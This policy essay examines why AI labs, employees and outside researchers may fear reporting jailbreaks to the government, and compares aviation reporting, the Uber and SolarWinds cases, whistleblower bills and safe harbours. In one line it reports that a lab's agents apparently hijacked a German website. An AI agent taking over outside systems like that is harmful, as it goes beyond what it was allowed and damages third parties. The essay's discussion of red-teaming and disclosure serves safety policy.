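Labs can also remove most of a spy agency's temptation to exploit a software flaw by telling the software's maker at the same time as the government. A flaw is useful to the agency only while the people who could fix it don't know about it. Anthropic already tells maintainers first about ordinary software flaws. This doesn't work for weaknesses in encryption, which have no single maintainer to tell. An outside reviewer with access to the secrets would be most valuable for those findings, because labs have to rely on the government's restraint.

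## Does fear of the consequences stop people from reporting?

A lab that trusts an intelligence agency not to exploit a finding may still not report it, because it expects officials to restrict the product. This would be a chilling effect, in which people refrain from useful and lawful conduct because they fear the consequences. Pilots and corporate security chiefs have argued with regulators about such effects for decades, and those disputes produced some evidence about what makes people report.

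### What there is to fear

Employees often know about a flaw before outsiders do. An engineer who thinks a lab is ignoring a serious jailbreak could lose their job for telling an official, or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Former staff may have signed severance terms that restrict what they can say. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' alleged use of such agreements has a chilling effect on current and former employees. The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, was promoting his own bill on the subject.

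A lab that reports to the government mainly fears for its business. Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 for nearly three weeks after the June order. After Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in encryption, the NSA reportedly asked both to pause the research. A written report can also reach a competitor or become evidence in a lawsuit.

Outside researchers usually have to break a company's rules to find vulnerabilities. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. A company can sue over a breach, but it can more easily close the researcher's account, which also ends any other work they were doing with the model. Some researchers lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

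If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves the picture as evidence may commit a crime, whatever their intentions. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed in 2026, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such cases.

Experts who comment on a finding can become targets too. After Anthropic brought in an outside security specialist to assess Amazon's report on Fable 5, the administration cast the specialist as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios.

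Business partners have more to lose than most researchers. If a company that builds products on a lab's model reports a jailbreak to officials, the lab may cut off the company's access, or a shutdown may take away something the company's customers use.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a lab finds a jailbreak in a model it has already released, and cares only about its own losses. A shutdown would cost it 100. Reporting the jailbreak would bring goodwill worth 2. If the lab hides the jailbreak, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes it, and exposure would cost the lab 50 on average in lost customers, fines and restrictions.

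The expected loss from hiding the flaw is therefore 20% of 50, or 10. If one report in ten leads to a shutdown, the expected loss from reporting is 10% of 100, minus 2 for goodwill, or 8, and the lab reports. If two reports in ten lead to a shutdown, that loss rises to 18, and the lab hides the flaw. The lab switches from reporting to hiding when the chance of a shutdown passes 12%.

A lab has to guess how likely it is that reporting a vulnerability will lead to a shutdown. One famous shutdown could raise that guess from one in ten to two in ten, even if officials treat most reports as they did before.

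A lab can also avoid the choice by not testing. Suppose the lab loses only 30 when a flaw is exposed if it can truthfully say it did not know. Its expected loss for each flaw that exists is then 20% of 30, or 6.

| What the lab does | Expected cost if 1 report in 10 leads to a shutdown | Expected cost if 2 in 10 do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports | 8 | 18 |
| Tests and hides the flaw | 10 | 10 |
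| Does not test | 6 | 6 |

On these numbers, the lab loses least in both cases by not testing. That is also the worst option for the public, because a lab can quietly fix a jailbreak it hides but not one it never looked for. Officials would also learn less. Gadget Review, citing the Washington Examiner, reports that the White House expected Anthropic to test its own models, patch jailbreaks and report its findings, because the government could not staff a permanent search across every commercial product.

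Heavier punishment for hiding flaws would not solve this on its own. If a lab lost 100 when a concealed flaw was exposed, its expected loss from hiding would be 20, and it would rather report even at the higher risk of a shutdown. But it would still do better not to test. If regulators treated a failure to test as seriously as concealment, with a loss of 50, the expected loss from not testing would be 10, and a lab facing the lower risk of a shutdown would test and report.

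A graded response would do more to encourage reporting. If officials usually limited one kind of task, at a loss to the lab of 20, and did so after two reports in ten, the lab would lose only 2 by reporting.

Real labs also test because they need to know whether their products work, and because many of their staff care about who gets hurt. The numbers therefore probably exaggerate the appeal of not testing, but they show that a policy aimed only at preventing concealment can push a lab to avoid testing, which is worse than concealing what it finds.

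### When a rival makes the report

A lab's competitor may welcome the shutdown that the lab fears. In the illustration, a rival that reports the lab's jailbreak bears none of the 100 and might gain some of the lab's customers.

Soon after the Fable 5 order, people speculated that OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, was responsible, according to Newswav's *The Full Story Behind the Fable 5 Suspension*. Reports later identified Amazon, which had mixed interests because it invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Accounts differ on whether Amazon warned Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan reported that it told Anthropic promptly, while Newswav, citing The Wall Street Journal, says it reportedly went to the Commerce Department before Anthropic. Neither account shows that Amazon wanted to harm Anthropic, and it would be odd for a large investor to want that.

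A report from someone with a bad motive can still be right. The motive is more likely to affect what the report leaves out, since a rival is unlikely to mention that its own model has the same weakness. Officials can check for this by trying the technique on several companies' models, including the reporter's, before they restrict any of them. Anthropic ran a similar comparison in June. Officials could also put their evidence in writing so that the accused lab can correct mistakes. Anthropic complained that they had not done this.

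Hostile reports could also discourage the private sharing that already happens. A member of the Frontier Model Forum will probably share fewer jailbreaks if it expects a competitor to take them to the Commerce Department. The Forum's agreement is not public, so it is unclear whether members are allowed to pass findings to the government.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight crashed into mountains in Virginia, killing 92 people. The crash added to calls for a study of human error in aviation, and the following April the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation rules, opened a voluntary reporting programme. Most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that they did not trust the FAA, partly because they thought it had manipulated or left out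 data in an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA then asked NASA, which studied aviation safety but could not punish pilots, to receive the reports.

The arrangement still exists. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA's staff pass it on with the reporter's name. They remove identifying details from the other reports, warn the FAA about urgent hazards, and look for patterns. The reporter gets part of the form back as a dated receipt. A rule bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except for reports about crimes or accidents.

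The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the same mistake in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. The FAA can then still record a violation. But under the terms in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
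- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

Supporters of the scheme point to two changes in the number of reports. The FAA ran a programme for reporting near collisions from 1968 to 1971. After about a year it withdrew immunity for people who reported, reports fell sharply, and the programme closed. When NASA took over the later scheme, reports rose about tenfold and soon passed 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000.

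These are before-and-after comparisons rather than experiments, and they come largely from people who were defending immunity before Congress in 1979. The tenfold rise is also weak evidence for immunity, because the FAA seems to have offered a similar waiver before NASA became involved. The differences were that reports now went to NASA and that the pilots' and controllers' organisations supported the programme. The failed near-collision programme is better evidence for immunity, whereas the rise mainly supports using an independent recipient.

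The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver in 1979. He said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but that the waiver had blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Representative John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%.

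They agreed that a report would protect only the person who filed it, instead of everyone involved in the incident, and that the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. This limited immunity was evidently enough to keep the scheme going, since it has now run on roughly these terms for more than four decades. Some people in aviation had predicted that pilots would stop reporting if the FAA weakened the waiver.

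An important weakness in the comparison with AI is that a lab may fear the remedy itself. When pilots reported that a runway was dangerously slick in the rain, the airport resurfaced it, and the pilots lost nothing. A lab that reports a jailbreak is reporting a fault in its own product, and a promise not to fine it would help little if officials could still take the model offline. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous because there are thousands of others, but it would be hard to disguise which of a few leading labs had sent a detailed report.

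### Two security chiefs in court

In October 2016, hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the FTC about the company's use of encryption.

According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Nobody told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that Uber's stored data was encrypted, though the hackers had found unencrypted data, and he misled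 Uber's next chief executive about the breach.

A jury convicted Uber's former chief security officer in October 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him $50,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2026, as reported in MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

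Sullivan was prosecuted and punished for hiding a breach, which should discourage labs from hiding their own. Security staff might take the case as a warning that a decision made under pressure can lead to a criminal trial, but Sullivan's conduct was very different from an honest mistake about when to report.

The appeals court also rejected the argument by Sullivan's lawyers that the nondisclosure agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access. It held that a company cannot make an illegal intrusion lawful in this way. Researchers whose tests of AI models might involve breaking into a company's computers therefore need permission beforehand, since the company's approval afterwards may not protect them from prosecution.

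The case against SolarWinds, a software company, came closer to punishing people for being candid. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its software, which let them into the networks of many customers, including federal agencies. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. As evidence, the SEC cited internal messages, presentations and voluntary assessments in which Brown and other staff pointed out weaknesses.

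Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations (2024), a group of more than 50 security professionals and industry bodies, objected in a court brief that staff would stop putting tentative concerns in writing, and that security chiefs would avoid routine assessments for fear of finding something they would have to publish. It also expected security chiefs to cooperate less with the government. The group wrote that the case had "probably" already discouraged open discussion in some companies, but gave no examples. Its members had an interest in limiting their own liability.

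A judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown in July 2024 (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. But according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. Brown won, but he was a defendant for two years, and a security chief deciding whether to write down a worry may think about that as much as about the result.

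### Do legal threats deter AI researchers?

Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors describe several ways in which fear changes research on AI models. Some people wait until someone else has tested a model without being punished, then copy that person's methods. Others study milder attacks than the ones they consider important, or share results only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions with colleagues and some experience of their own. They show that some experienced testers are afraid, but they can't be used to estimate how many tests were never run.

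Social media companies have also sent cease-and-desist letters to people who studied their platforms, and software companies have threatened or sued academics who found security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, notes that academics who report flaws have met inconsistent treatment and even hostility. It also cites a team that told several companies about a weakness in their language software and received little response. Getting little response gives researchers less reason to take a legal risk the next time.

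Many researchers don't know where to send a report, which can stop them from reporting even if they don't fear the consequences. Some post their jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers can read them. Only three of the 12 systems in the 2026 survey by Longpre and colleagues accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the CERT Coordination Center and the AI Incident Database. Clearer directions on where to report and more anonymous forms might produce as many reports as a new law, and would cost much less.

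### What the labs have done since June 2026

After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic had the most reason to become secretive, but it publicly promised to tell the government more. Anthropic had just negotiated to get its product back, so the promise is not a reliable sign of what it would have chosen freely.

The encryption findings are more informative, because Anthropic and OpenAI reported them when they could easily have kept them to themselves. However, officials had no released product to take offline in response, and a lab that hid such a weakness would have faced heavy blame if a hostile state had used it. The reports show that the labs were still talking to the government, but not that they would voluntarily report a serious jailbreak of their most profitable model.

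OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website in May. The company's silence about this began before the Fable 5 order, so fear of a similar order can't explain why it started.

There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. Public statements can't settle the question, since a lab that withholds a finding has no reason to announce that it did. It would help more to compare how many jailbreaks the labs reported to CAISI and to each other before and after June, and how much testing they did before each release.

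### Protection for employees

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI developers. Congress is considering a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in the Senate in May 2025 |
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
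| What may they report? | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology |
| Whom may they tell? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague responsible for risk who can investigate | A regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |

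SB 53 would protect a safety tester who reasonably believes that an unfixed jailbreak could help someone kill more than 50 people with a chemical weapon. It probably would not protect a salesperson who learned the same thing from a customer, because assessing such risks is not part of the salesperson's job. The law also requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

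The federal bill covers more people, but its wording could mislead them. It defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a lapse that could let someone acquire the technology, for example by stealing a model's weights, so a jailbreak does not qualify. An employee who reported a jailbreak would have to argue that the lab had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial danger. The bill might therefore not protect someone who went to officials on the day the lab learned of the problem.

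A court might also decide that an engineer who reported a jailbreak to CAISI or the NSA had told the wrong office. The bill lists regulators and law enforcement agencies as recipients, but CAISI has no regulatory powers, and the NSA is an intelligence agency. SB 53's phrase "a federal authority" seems to include both. Congress could easily fix the problem by naming CAISI in the bill.

Under the bill, an employee who wins a retaliation case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. They would complain first to the Labor Department and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. No contract could remove these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. A nondisclosure agreement would therefore not let an employer punish an employee for a lawful report to a listed official, but it could still forbid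 the employee to tell a journalist or a rival lab.

Twenty-two organisations wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a wtfvote.us page that tracks the bill, lists no action since it was referred to that committee on the day senators introduced it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

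Neither law would protect an independent researcher or a business customer, since neither works for the lab.

### A safe harbour for outsiders

Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors propose a legal and technical safe harbour for independent researchers. The legal part is a company's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. The technical part is a promise not to close their accounts for doing so. A company could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance, or explain each suspension and offer an appeal.

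The technical part matters because automated systems may close an account before anyone asks why its owner was requesting dangerous information. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers this kind of protection by disabling account bans for them, but a graduate student normally doesn't have it. The authors also thought that researchers with friends at a company got into its official access programmes more easily, which is one reason they want outside institutions to make some of the decisions.

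In 2025 many of the same researchers asked developers to extend such promises to every kind of flaw, including those unrelated to computer security. This would fill a gap in existing protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, which it defines as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". A prosecutor might not count a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent as either. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

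A company's promise not to penalize researchers for testing its model does not bind prosecutors or other labs whose models have the same weakness. Criminals could also claim to be researchers after the company catches them. That risk is a good reason to require researchers to register, or to report promptly and keep dangerous output private, but it does not justify prohibiting the tests. The company can still ban anyone who breaks the conditions.

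### Separating the recipient from the enforcer

The aviation scheme works partly because pilots report their mistakes to a different agency from the one that punishes them. AI labs do not have this separation. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5. The department's export-control chief says that analysing such risks is CAISI's job. A lab that shows CAISI a weakness therefore has reason to worry about who else in the department will hear of it.

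Congress could move CAISI, or let labs report to a body with no power over them, such as the CERT Coordination Center. That body would confirm the vulnerability, help the lab fix it and warn other affected companies. It would tell an enforcement agency only in cases set out in advance, as NASA does with reports of crimes and accidents. For AI, those cases might be a jailbreak above a certain severity that the lab cannot contain, or evidence that someone is already using a jailbreak to cause harm.

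A rule limiting how the government may use reports could work without moving any office. The FAA may not use a pilot's own report to punish that pilot, but it can act on evidence from other sources. Congress could similarly bar the Commerce Department from penalising a lab based only on information the lab volunteered.

Such a rule would not have protected Fable 5, because the report came from Amazon. But it might give a lab that knows a partner or rival could find the same jailbreak a reason to report first, while the protection is still available. The rule would therefore need to credit the lab for reporting before officials hear from anyone else, as the aviation scheme does with its dated receipt.

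### Too much protection

Bond told a meeting of aviators in 1979 that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." The blank forms supported his point. A lab with complete immunity could release a model with weak safeguards and send the government a long list of its weaknesses without fixing any of them, which would leave users no safer.

Fear of punishment also gives a lab more reason to test early and delay a product that isn't ready. If reporting a serious failure removed all the consequences, the lab would lose part of that incentive.

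A government also cannot promise not to act on what it learns. If a lab reported that anyone could use its model to design a dangerous pathogen, and the lab could not block those requests, officials would need the power to stop access that day. A rule that prevented this because the lab had been honest would be indefensible.

Immunity should therefore cover punishment, such as fines, and leave officials free to protect the public. In aviation, reporting a problem can protect a pilot's licence, but officials can still close a dangerous runway. Since labs fear a shutdown more than a fine, the government would also have to make shutdowns more predictable. It could promise to provide written evidence, allow time for repairs unless the danger is immediate, and use the mildest measure that would work. These promises would make needless shutdowns less likely and less harmful, while preserving the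 government's power to order necessary ones.

The exclusions in the aviation scheme also suggest which labs should lose protection. A lab would not qualify if it knew about a serious jailbreak before release and said nothing, missed a legal reporting deadline, or reported only after a journalist called. The aviation scheme also requires a pilot to have had no recorded violation for five years. That condition would not suit labs, because testers find jailbreaks so often that a lab would probably fail it within a week.
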